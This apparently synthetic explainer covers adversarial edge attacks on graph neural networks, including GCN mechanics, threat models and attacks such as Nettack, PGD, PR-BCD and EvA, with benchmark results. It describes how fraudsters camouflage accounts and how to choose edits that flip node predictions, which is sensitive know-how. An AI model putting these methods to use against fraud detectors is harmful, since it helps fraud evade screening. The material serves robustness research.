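# Defences for graph neural networks against adversarial edits

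## How can changing a few edges change what a graph neural network predicts?

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means that one paper cites the other. In a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers. Nodes usually also have features, which are lists of numbers that describe them, such as which words occur in a paper's abstract. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. After k rounds of this computation, a node's representation depends on everything within k steps of it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) covers twelve fields that use GNNs, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

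Most research on attacks concerns node classification, in which a model is given the labels of a few nodes (such as the topic of a paper or the honesty of an account) and has to predict the rest. Fraud detection shows why attacks on edges are a realistic worry. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) treat each review or transaction as a node that is either benign or suspicious, and connect two nodes when they share, say, a user or a device. The graph is informative because fraudsters with the same goal tend to connect with each other. But fraudsters also control some of those links. By posting ordinary reviews or connecting to reputable users, they can surround a suspicious node with so many benign ones that averaging over the neighbours hides the signs of fraud. Dou and colleagues call this relation camouflage,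 and *SCFCRC* (2025), a later fraud detector, addresses the same behaviour. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) use data on spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance to simulate organised gangs that add fake nodes to the graph so that their existing fraud nodes pass as benign.

### The graph convolutional network

The model that nearly every attack and defence uses as its baseline is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its usual form has two layers:

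$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\sigma(\hat{A} X W_0)\,W_1\big)$$

In the formula, X is the feature matrix, with one row per node and one column per feature. Kipf and Welling compute Â from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. They first add the identity matrix to A, so that every node counts as its own neighbour, then divide the entry for nodes u and v by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's degree (its number of neighbours) plus one. Multiplying X by Â therefore replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours' features.

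The matrix W₀ turns these mixed features into hidden features, and the ReLU function σ sets the negative ones to zero. The second Â mixes each node's hidden features with those of its neighbours. W₁ turns the result into one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, so row v of Z holds the class probabilities of node v. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ until the labelled nodes receive high probability for their true class. Kipf and Welling used only 20 labelled nodes per class on their citation networks.

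The learned matrices W₀ and W₁ are the same for every node, and the graph enters the computation only through Â. Editing the graph after training therefore changes the computation for a node without changing any parameters. Because Â occurs twice, the edit may be up to two steps away from the node whose prediction it changes.

A graph neural network's accuracy can depend heavily on the edges. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached an accuracy of 0.80, while a two-layer network without the graph reached only 0.56. The gain depends on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share labels or features. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so averaging over citations cancels noise in the word counts while preserving information about the topic. In a graph with the opposite tendency, heterophily, neighbours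 mostly differ, and the same averaging can make predictions worse. An attacker who connects a node to one of another class in effect adds a little heterophily at a point chosen to cause an error.

Most experiments use four citation networks, Cora, Cora ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, in which each node is a paper, its features record words and its label is its topic. In the versions used in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), Cora has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, Cora ML has 2,810 and 7,981, Citeseer has 2,100 and 3,668, and Pubmed has 19,717 and 44,324. Some studies give larger counts for Cora and Citeseer because they also keep nodes outside the largest connected piece of the graph. The average node has between 3.5 and 5.7 neighbours, depending on the network, and this affects almost every result in the field.

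### How many edges it takes

Suppose that a node and its d neighbours each contribute +1 to a plain average, and that a positive average means the correct class. An attacker attaches k new neighbours worth −1 each. The average becomes

$$\frac{d+1-k}{d+1+k}$$

and turns negative only when k exceeds d + 1. A node with one neighbour falls to three new edges, a node with three neighbours to five, and a node with fifty neighbours to fifty-two. Low-degree nodes fall first.

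Real models are often more fragile than this, partly because a contribution need not be −1. A single new neighbour contributing −M makes the average negative whenever M exceeds d + 1, and averaging puts no limit on M. Chen and colleagues express this through the breakdown point, a term from robust statistics for the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push a function's output arbitrarily far. The weighted mean inside a GCN has the lowest possible breakdown point, because one bad input is enough however many good ones there are. Real nodes have finite features, so the breakdown point describes the worst conceivable neighbour and does not predict how often attacks succeed on actual data.

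The normalisation in Â adds a second weakness, because it gives more weight to neighbours with fewer links. If an attacker adds a fourth neighbour to a target that had three, an original neighbour with 19 links enters the sum with weight 1/√(5 × 20) = 0.10. A new neighbour that had only one link before the attack enters with weight 1/√(5 × 3) = 0.26, about two and a half times as much.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, froze it, and tried every possible single-edge change at each node. Adding one edge changed the predicted class of 79.6 per cent of the nodes in Cora and 84.7 per cent in Citeseer. Deleting one edge did so for only about 14 per cent in either graph, and allowing both kinds of edit changed no more predictions than allowing additions alone. Adding one edge changed the prediction even for a Cora node that had twelve neighbours and shared its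 class with every node within two steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found that all the attacks they examined tended to add edges rather than delete them, and to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels.

Figures of 80 per cent are close to an upper limit, though. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks and one naive baseline against GCNs with tuned settings, also with one edit and a frozen model. The published attacks flipped between 23 and 36 per cent of the targets on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Chen and colleagues had tried every edge against the trained model itself and counted every node in the graph. The attacks in the benchmark instead planned their edits on a substitute model and had to flip 50 chosen nodes per run, all correctly classified beforehand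 and including the ten nodes with the highest degree. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. The safest reading is that changing one edge can flip the prediction for most nodes in these sparse graphs, and that an attacker without the model finds such an edge for perhaps a third of them.

Degree protects a node only if the attacker's allowance does not grow with it. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), whose *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* introduced the attack Nettack, allowed d + 2 edits against a target with d neighbours, which is also the smallest number that beats the plain average above. They tested poisoning, retraining the model after the edits. The share of targets still classified correctly was 0.3 per cent for nodes with one to five neighbours and 5 per cent for nodes with a hundred or more, so high degree gave almost no protection.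 Ngo and colleagues also tested poisoning, but allowed only one to five edits regardless of degree. Misclassification rates for high-degree nodes on undefended models were then between 5 and 28 per cent. They argue that small, sparse benchmark graphs have made attacks look stronger than they would be on real networks, where average degrees are much higher. That is a fair point about hubs, but it is less reassuring for fraud detection if the account that matters is a new one with two or three links.

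### What the attacker can see and change

An attack needs a threat model, which states when the attacker acts, what they know, what they want and how much they may change. Results under different threat models are not comparable, and comparing them has caused much confusion about which defences work.

An evasion attack edits the graph after training, while the model's parameters stay fixed. A poisoning attack edits the graph before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, a small pattern of nodes or edges, during training and activates it at test time. Researchers disagree about which setting is more realistic. Zügner and colleagues consider evasion unrealistic for node classification in a single graph, because the nodes to be classified already take part in training and the owner would retrain the model on the manipulated data.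 Chen and colleagues consider attacks on single nodes after training more practical. The answer seems to depend on the deployment. A fraud detector that scores today's accounts with last month's parameters faces evasion attacks, the setting that Choi and colleagues assume.

In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, one edit by Nettack flipped an average of 27.8 per cent of targets under evasion and 32.5 per cent after retraining. Evasion nevertheless seems easier for the attacker because the model stays fixed, as Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) say in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* Retraining may by itself change the predictions for some nodes that were already close to being misclassified. Whatever the cause, results from one setting do not carry over to the other.

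Knowledge comes in degrees:

- A white-box attacker has the model, its parameters and all the data. This is the worst case, and the appropriate one for judging a defence.
- A surrogate-based attacker sees the graph, the features and at least some labels, but not the model. He trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, attacks that, and transfers the edits to the real one.
- A restricted black-box attacker sees only the graph and the features. He has no parameters, no labels and no predictions from the model.

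Researchers use these names inconsistently. Choi and colleagues call their attack black-box even though it uses some labels and a surrogate model. Ngo and colleagues call such a setting grey-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers without labels.

An attack may be local, meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, or global, meant to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Nettack was a local attack. According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), Zügner and Günnemann were also the first to study global attacks. A fraudster with one account to protect needs a local attack, which leaves fewer traces than a global one.

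A local attack can change the prediction for a target without touching the target's own edges. Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which alter the target itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes, such as accounts that the fraudster has hijacked. Influencer attacks work because a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends on nodes up to two steps away, but they are much weaker than direct attacks. In the poisoning experiments on Cora, 1 per cent of the targets were still classified correctly after a direct attack, compared with 67 per cent after an influencer attack.

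The budget is the maximum number of edges the attacker may change. Mujkanovic and colleagues set it at 5 per cent of all edges for global evasion, or about 400 edges in Cora ML. For local attacks, they set it at the target node's degree. A budget is only a rough measure of whether edits would go unnoticed. Zügner and colleagues also required the edited graph to keep nearly the same degree distribution as the original, and found that Nettack still succeeded.

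Some attackers cannot rewire existing nodes, because that takes privileged access to the data, but they can open new accounts. Node injection adds new nodes, with features the attacker chooses, and permits only edges that touch at least one new node. It has separate budgets for nodes and edges. Choi and colleagues prefer it for fraud because it does not require privileged access. Rewiring and node injection exploit the same averaging, but a defence tuned to one may miss the other, since an attacker can choose an injected node's features to make it look like a suitable neighbour.

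### The evasion problem

Attackers and defenders measure success by the classification margin, the score of a node's true class minus the highest score of any other class. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and the other two classes 0.2 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the node.

With these pieces the evasion attack becomes an optimisation problem, which Mujkanovic and colleagues write in essentially this form:

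$$\max_{\tilde{A}}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The model f has parameters θ, fixed at the values learned by training on the clean graph A. The attacker searches over edited graphs Ã for the one with the largest loss ℓ, which grows as the predictions for the true labels y get worse. For a local attack, the loss can be the target's margin with its sign reversed. ‖Ã − A‖₀ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. The bound is 2Δ for a budget of Δ edges because each undirected edge occupies two entries, one for each order of its endpoints. In a poisoning attack, θ would also depend on Ã, so each candidate graph would require a new round of training.

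The most damaging set of edits is hard to find because there are so many combinations. A target node in Cora has 2,484 possible partners, so Chen and colleagues could test every single-edge change, but five edits at the same node can be combined in about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways. An edge is also either present or absent, so an attacker can't use the tiny continuous adjustments that work against image classifiers. Attack algorithms therefore only approximate the best edits, and a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better search might have succeeded. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, while certificates (proofs that no edit within the budget changes a prediction) give a lower bound.

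### A small graph and its spectrum

Several attacks and defences work on the eigenvalues of the graph. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector u that multiplication by A merely stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Au = λu, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. The adjacency matrix of an undirected graph is symmetric, and any symmetric matrix is a sum of simple pieces, one for each eigenvector:

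$$A = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^{\top}$$

where the eigenvectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The singular values of such a matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Keeping only the pieces with the largest singular values gives a low-rank approximation of A, which one well-known defence feeds to the GCN in place of the graph itself.

A graph filter keeps the Laplacian's eigenvectors and changes its eigenvalues. Kipf and Welling derived the GCN from filters on the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Eigenvectors of L with small eigenvalues vary little between neighbouring nodes, and those with large eigenvalues change sharply across edges. If we add an edge from every node to itself before computing L, then Â equals I − L. Each GCN layer therefore multiplies a component with Laplacian eigenvalue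 μ by 1 − μ. This leaves smooth components almost unchanged and nearly removes those with μ near 1.

A graph of eight nodes can show the effect of an adversarial edge. Nodes 1 to 4 are all connected to each other, and so are nodes 5 to 8, which gives six edges in each group. Each node in the first group has a single feature, +1, and belongs to one class. Each node in the second has the feature −1 and belongs to the other class. The attacker adds one edge, between nodes 4 and 5.

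Before the attack, A has the eigenvalue 3 twice, once for each group, and −1 six times. Afterwards, its eigenvalues are 3.30, 2.79, −0.30, −1 four times, and −1.79. The singular values change from 3 twice and 1 six times to 3.30, 2.79, 1.79, 1 four times, and 0.30. Adding one edge to the original twelve has visibly changed the spectrum, though the two largest values still come from the two groups.

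The change in Â is easier to interpret. In the clean graph, its eigenvalues are 1 (twice) and 0 (six times), and multiplying by Â replaces each node's value with the average of its group, so the pattern that separates the groups keeps its full strength through any number of layers. The added edge lowers that pattern's eigenvalue from 1 to 0.91, so each layer loses some of the distinction between the classes. After two multiplications by Â, leaving out the learned matrices and σ, node 4's value has dropped from 1 to 0.65. The other three nodes in its group, whose edges the attacker did not change, have dropped to 0.88.

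All four remain on the correct side of zero. With features of ±1, joining node 4 to every node of the other group would only bring its plain average to zero. By the argument above, making the average negative would take more than four new neighbours, and the other group has only four nodes. If node 5 had the feature −5 instead of −1, the single edge between nodes 4 and 5 would make node 4's plain average negative.

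## How does an attacker who knows the model choose which edges to change?

An attacker who has the model and its parameters can measure the effect of any edit by making it on a copy of the graph and running the model. Trying every combination of edits this way would take far too long, so most attacks use the gradient to estimate the effects of many edits at once. The gradient contains the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of the adjacency matrix. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, produces all these rates.

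The gradient is accurate for small changes, but adding an edge changes its entry in the adjacency matrix from 0 to 1, and the gradient at 0 may poorly predict the resulting change in the loss.

Suppose a model's output depends on a single edge through F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), where x is 0 without the edge and 1 with it. Adding the edge raises F from 0 to 1. But F stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs with slope 2, so the gradient at x = 0 is 0, and an attacker who relied on it would conclude that adding the edge does nothing. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 1 gives 1, the exact change in F, because the gradient is 0 on the first half of the path and 2 on the second.

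A GCN produces a milder version of the same error because the weights in Â depend on the nodes' degrees. In the eight-node graph above, joining nodes 4 and 5 lowered node 4's value from 1 to 0.65, a drop of 0.35. If we let that edge's weight vary from 0 to 1, the gradient at 0 predicts a drop of 0.53. Deleting the edge between nodes 4 and 1 instead lowers the value by 0.07, and the gradient predicts 0.06. The attacker needs only a correct ranking of the edits, and the gradient still ranks the addition above the deletion even though both predicted sizes are wrong.

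Gradient rankings can also fail. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) sampled possible edges around nodes in Cora ML and compared each edge's gradient with the actual effect of flipping it. For every node they examined, they found several edges whose gradient had the wrong sign, so the flip raised the loss when the gradient predicted a decrease, or the reverse.

### Integrated gradients

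Wu and colleagues tried to correct this error with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had proposed in 2017 as a way to explain a network's predictions. The method compares the actual input x with a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and gives the i-th component of the input the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

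As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral is the average gradient for component i along that line, and the factor in front is how far that component moves.

The scores of all components add up to F(x) − F(x′). If only one component differs from the baseline, its score is therefore the exact effect of changing it, as in the example of ReLU(2x − 1). If several differ, the method divides the total change among them, and a component's score may not equal the effect of changing it alone. For example, if x and y represent two missing edges and F(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1), adding either edge alone leaves F at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. Integrated gradients along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give each edge a score of ½.

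A computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. For ReLU(2x − 1), five points give 1.2, while twenty give the correct value of 1. A function with sharp bends therefore needs more points.

### IG-FGSM and IG-JSMA

Wu and colleagues used these scores to adapt two older attacks on image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) uses the derivatives of the class scores to find and change the inputs that most affect the predicted class. The adapted versions differ in the function F, which is the GCN's loss in IG-FGSM and the probability that the GCN gives to a class in IG-JSMA. An attacker who wants any misclassification tries to lower the probability of the class that the model currently predicts for the target node.

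Deletions and additions need different baselines. For deletions, the baseline is the all-zero matrix, a graph without edges, and the path leads from there to the real graph. For additions, it is the all-one matrix J, in which every node is a neighbour of every other, and the path removes edges until it arrives at the real graph. With A as the real adjacency matrix, the scores are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{k}{m}A\big)}{\partial A_{ij}} \ \text{ for existing edges}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(J + \tfrac{k}{m}(A - J)\big)}{\partial A_{ij}} \ \text{ for missing ones}$$

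For a missing edge, the definition would put a minus sign in front, since the entry falls from 1 to 0 along the path. Wu and colleagues leave it out so that a score means the same thing for existing and missing edges. Existing edges with large positive scores support the current prediction and are worth deleting, while missing edges with large negative scores would undermine it and are worth adding.

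IG-JSMA then sorts the possible edge flips by how much they should lower the probability, and sorts changes to the nodes' features the same way in a separate list. It compares the top entries of the two lists, makes the more promising change, moves down that list by one, and repeats until it has used up the budget. At each flip, the attacker can also check that the graph keeps whatever statistics a defender might inspect.

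The algorithm needs m backward passes for each baseline. Twenty points were enough in one of the paper's examples, and Wu and colleagues used more for targets with low classification margins. The algorithm computes all scores once, on the original graph, so it ignores how one flip changes the value of the next. The all-one baseline, which connects every node to every other, is a further approximation. On that graph, a GCN averages over all nodes and gives each the same prediction. Part of every score for a missing edge therefore comes from graphs that hardly resemble the real one, and whether the ranking is still reliable can only be determined by experiment.

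IG-JSMA did better than the ordinary JSMA attack in the main experiments, though all of these retrained the model on the edited graph and so measured poisoning. Wu and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen nodes in each of three networks. After JSMA, the share of nodes still classified correctly was 0.04 on Cora, 0.06 on Citeseer and 0.04 on Polblogs, a network of political blogs. After IG-JSMA, it was 0.00, 0.01 and 0.01. Of the 300 nodes, 14 were still classified correctly after JSMA and 2 after IG-JSMA, a consistent improvement on an attack that already succeeded almost every time. Average classification margins also differed modestly. On 40 targets in Cora ML, again after retraining, the margin was −0.897 under IG-JSMA, −0.839 under Nettack and −0.828 under JSMA.

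The paper gives much less evidence for evasion, where the model's parameters stay fixed. It comes from one illustration, the neighbourhood of a single target node. Wu and colleagues deleted each edge in turn, recorded how far the predicted probability moved, and compared these true effects with the two kinds of gradient. Most edges did not matter, but ordinary gradients gave nearly all of them some importance. Integrated gradients with 20 points matched the true effects closely. However, this check covers only deletions, and successful attacks consist mostly of additions, for which integrated gradients use the more doubtful baseline.

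Integrated gradients serve only the attack in this paper. Its defence is a filter that removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features.

Attackers can use other explanation methods in the same way. In *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023) ran two programs that identify which edges a GNN's predictions depend on, then rewired only the nodes that those edges connect. This white-box evasion attack targets overall accuracy. On three kinds of GNN, adding edges between classes did more damage than deleting edges within a class, which agrees with the single-edge tests on Cora and Citeseer described above.

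### The single-step attack and Nettack

The attack that requires the least computation, which Mujkanovic and colleagues call the fast gradient attack, uses a single forward and backward pass. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the clean graph, reverses its sign for existing edges (since deleting an edge lowers its entry in the adjacency matrix), and flips the highest-ranked edges all at once, up to the budget. Because the attack treats the loss as a linear function of the adjacency matrix, it can misjudge the effect of a single flip and ignores how flips interact, the two errors described above. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend it mainly for quick prototypes, before an evaluator moves on to a stronger attack.

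Nettack takes a different shortcut. Rather than estimate the effect of a flip on the real model, it computes the effect exactly on a simpler one. Zügner and colleagues remove the function σ from the two-layer GCN, after which the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W and the class scores become Â²XW. They train this linear surrogate on the clean graph. For a target node v that the model assigns to class c₀, the attacker then maximises

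$$\max_{c \neq c_0}\ [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc_0}$$

which is the surrogate's classification margin with its sign reversed. (Softmax divides all classes by the same number, so it drops out of the difference between their log-probabilities.)

When only edges change, XW is a fixed table of class scores with one row per node. The target's score is a weighted sum of these rows, with weights taken from the target's row of Â². Each flip changes only a few of the weights, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each weight in constant time. In the eight-node graph, adding the edge between nodes 4 and 5 would give the 0.65 computed above, while deleting the edge between nodes 4 and 1 would give 0.93, so the attacker would add the edge.

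Nettack is a greedy algorithm that makes the best single change, updates the graph and repeats, without reconsidering earlier choices. It can change node features as well as edges. Before scoring the edge flips, it discards those that fail a test for changes to the degree distribution. The test is so strict that it would flag 95 per cent of pairs of samples drawn from the same distribution. Mujkanovic and colleagues leave this restriction out of their attacks because it barely affects an attack's success.

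The cost is proportional to

$$\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N t + D)$$

for a budget of Δ, where |𝒜| is the number of nodes the attacker can edit directly, N the number of nodes in the graph, t the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and D the number of features. For a direct attack, |𝒜| is 1. This is affordable on citation networks, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review of the field, considers Nettack too slow for large graphs.

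Strictly speaking, Nettack is a surrogate-based attack, not a white-box one. Under the usual assumptions, set out in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), the attacker does not know the architecture of the model under attack. The edits work only to the extent that they transfer from the linear surrogate to that model. An attacker with full access can bring the surrogate closer to the model by giving it the model's weights, as Mujkanovic and colleagues do in some of their experiments. The surrogate still lacks the nonlinearity σ, so the best flip for the surrogate may not be the best one for the model.

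### Letting edges take fractional values

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the 0-or-1 problem by suspending it until the end. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give each pair of nodes a variable s between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of flipping that pair. A value of 0.3 turns a missing edge into an edge of weight 0.3 and reduces an existing one to 0.7. A GCN can process weighted edges, so the attacker can take many small gradient steps, as in an attack on an image:

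$$s^{(t)} = \Pi\big[\,s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f(s^{(t-1)})\,\big]$$

Here η is the step size and f is an attack loss that falls as the predictions get worse. Π is the projection, which returns s to the permitted range after each step. It first clips each value to between 0 and 1. If the clipped values add up to more than the budget, it instead subtracts the same amount from each original value and clips the results, with the amount set so that the total equals the budget. For example, with a budget of one edge and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, it subtracts 0.25 from each and gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

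After the last step, the attacker uses the probabilities to choose which edges to change. The attacker draws several random graphs, flipping the edge between each pair of nodes with that pair's probability, and keeps the most damaging graph that is within the budget. Xu and colleagues took 200 steps and drew 20 graphs.

PGD raised the share of misclassified test nodes in Cora from 18.2 to 28.0 per cent on a fixed GCN when it could change up to 5 per cent of the edges. A greedy gradient attack reached 25.2 per cent, and a heuristic that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them reached only 18.9 per cent. On Citeseer, PGD raised the error rate from 28.9 per cent to between 36.0 and 37.1 per cent, depending on the loss, while the greedy attack reached 34.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues also attacked a model that retrains during the attack (a poisoning setting). They measured an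 error rate of up to 30.8 per cent on Cora in this setting, but caution that poor retraining may account for some of the errors.

Unlike a greedy attack, PGD can undo an early choice. But it optimises over graphs with fractional edges, and the best such graph may have no good counterpart with whole edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this the relaxation gap and consider it one of the method's two main weaknesses. The other is that the attack needs a variable and a gradient for every pair of nodes, and Pubmed has about 194 million pairs.

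The choice of loss also affects which edges the attacker changes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so a global attack can use its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore apply the hyperbolic tangent to each node's margin. The curve is steep near zero, where predictions flip, and nearly flat for nodes whose classification is clearly right or wrong.

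*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler et al., 2021) introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) to handle larger graphs. At each step, the attacker computes gradients only for a random block of node pairs and leaves all other pairs unflipped. After the projection, promising pairs stay in the block and new random pairs replace the rest. As in PGD, the projection enforces the budget only on average, and the attacker draws several graphs at the end and keeps the best.

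Memory now depends on the block size rather than the square of the number of nodes. A block of 500,000 pairs, the setting Akhondzadeh and colleagues used, covers about 0.26 per cent of the pairs in Pubmed. On a large graph, the attacker therefore leaves many pairs unexamined. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* argues that an effective attack doesn't need to examine them all, and on small graphs PR-BCD did about as well as the full version, sometimes better. The block size mattered more on larger graphs.

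### Running the model on every candidate

An attacker does not need gradients or surrogates to attack a single target node. Mujkanovic and colleagues use an attack they call greedy brute force. For each edge change the budget allows, the attacker tries every possible flip that touches the target or one of its neighbours, runs the real model on each edited graph, and keeps the flip that does the most damage. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the target.

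The number of model runs grows in proportion to Δnd, for n nodes and a target with d neighbours. In Cora, a target with four neighbours requires about 12,000 runs per edit. The method is impractical for a global attack. Cora has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes and a budget of 5 per cent allows about 250 edits, so the attack would require nearly 800 million runs.

The search measures the effect of each edit exactly, but it leaves out edits three steps away, which can also influence the target slightly because of the normalisation in Â. The main approximation is that the attacker chooses edits greedily, one at a time. In the example of ReLU(x + y − 1), neither edge has any effect alone, so the attacker would have no reason to add the first. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found the reverse problem in Cora ML, where two flips that each lower the loss can raise it when made together.

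### Evolutionary search

EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm that searches over whole sets of edits instead of adding them one by one. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, no longer than the budget allows, and the search begins with 1,024 random lists. In each generation, the attacker applies each list to the graph, runs the model and records its accuracy on the nodes under attack. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two lists at random and takes the one that leaves the lower accuracy. It then splices two parents together at 30 random points and replaces about 1 per cent of the entries with new pairs. The best lists carry over unchanged to the next generation, and the search runs for 500 generations.

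Dai and colleagues had already tried a genetic algorithm in 2018, with poor results. Akhondzadeh and colleagues improved on it with two changes. They score each list of edits directly by the model's accuracy, which PGD can't do because accuracy has no useful gradient. They also require each new pair of nodes to include one under attack that the model still classifies correctly, so that the search doesn't waste edits on nodes the model already misclassifies. Scoring by accuracy accounts for most of the improvement. In a test on Cora ML with a budget of 5 per cent, a genetic search with neither change left accuracy at 78.9 per cent. Restricting the new pairs alone lowered it to 72.5, scoring by accuracy alone lowered it to 54.0, and the two together lowered it to 53.0.

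The experiments concern evasion. Akhondzadeh and colleagues train each model on a part of the graph that excludes the test nodes, so that it cannot resist the attack simply by remembering the clean graph. Averaged over their experiments, EvA lowers accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. With a budget of 10 per cent, the accuracy of an ordinary GCN was as follows:

| Network | PR-BCD | EvA |
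|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Citeseer | 74.3% | 58.3% |
| Pubmed | 55.5% | 42.9% |

The budget here is a percentage of the edges that touch the nodes under attack, so it allows far fewer edits than the same percentage of all edges. In Cora ML, a 5 per cent budget is roughly 75 edges for 281 test nodes. EvA cut accuracy on those nodes from 81.1 to 53.0 per cent, or about one additional error per edge changed. PR-BCD caused about half as many additional errors.

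EvA's advantage varies with the network and the budget. On Cora ML, it was under two points with a budget of 1 per cent. On a denser network of computer products sold by Amazon, it was 4.3 points at 1 per cent but only 1.2 at 5 per cent, which is less than the variation between runs. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation network, the basic version did slightly worse than PR-BCD at 1 per cent. EvA did better only when Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the target nodes into groups and attacked the groups in turn, which also improved PR-BCD considerably.

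EvA has to be modified to attack a single node, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and so doesn't show which failed edits came closer to succeeding. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent of the margin instead. PR-BCD did better when only one edge could be changed, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten edits per target node in Cora ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2.

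EvA needs only the model's predictions and the true labels, not its parameters or gradients, but it has to query the model many times. A population of 1,024 over 500 generations requires predictions on 512,000 edited graphs. Someone who has the model can combine many of these graphs into one large graph and process them together, and storing the candidates takes little memory because each is a short list of node pairs. An outsider would have to submit all the edited graphs to someone else's system, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries may be unrealistic. For now, EvA is more useful for testing one's own model than for attacking someone else's.

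Gradient attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. A GCN appeared to keep 66.5 per cent accuracy on Cora ML when PR-BCD changed 5 per cent of the edges, but EvA cut this to 53.0 per cent with the same budget. Akhondzadeh and colleagues raised PR-BCD's block size from 500 to 4 million pairs and also increased its number of steps, with no noticeable gain, whereas EvA kept improving with larger populations and more generations. A stronger attack could therefore probably push accuracy below EvA's figures too. For defended and undefended models alike, robustness figures from gradient attacks with budgets of many edges are best read as upper bounds that may be ten points or more too high. Figures for a single edit are more reliable where the evaluator has tried every edge, because no other search can find a more damaging edit.

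## Can an attacker succeed without seeing the model's parameters, labels or predictions?

Every attack described so far uses the model's parameters, its predictions or the nodes' labels. A restricted black-box attacker has none of these, so it cannot compute a loss to maximise. It needs a substitute that depends only on the graph and features and gets worse when the predictions do.

*A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack that works without the model's parameters, labels or predictions. GF-Attack (GF stands for graph filter) targets the step in which a GNN mixes features across edges, because that step contains no learned parameters. With one changed edge per target, it lowered a GCN's accuracy by roughly four to eight percentage points in most experiments. An attacker who has the model can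 do far more damage with one edge.

### Four models as graph filters

Nettack's surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity σ, computes Â²XW. Only the weights W come from training, so anyone who has the graph and features can work out how an edit changes the mixed features Â²X. Simplified graph convolution (SGC) is the same linear model. Chang and colleagues derive their attack for SGC and apply it to the GCN because the two filter features in a similar way.

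Two older methods, DeepWalk and LINE, can also be treated as filters, because both implicitly factorise a matrix built from the graph's adjacency matrix, as earlier research had shown. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on a walk. LINE does much the same with direct neighbours only. Neither uses node features, and a separate classifier predicts labels from the vectors.

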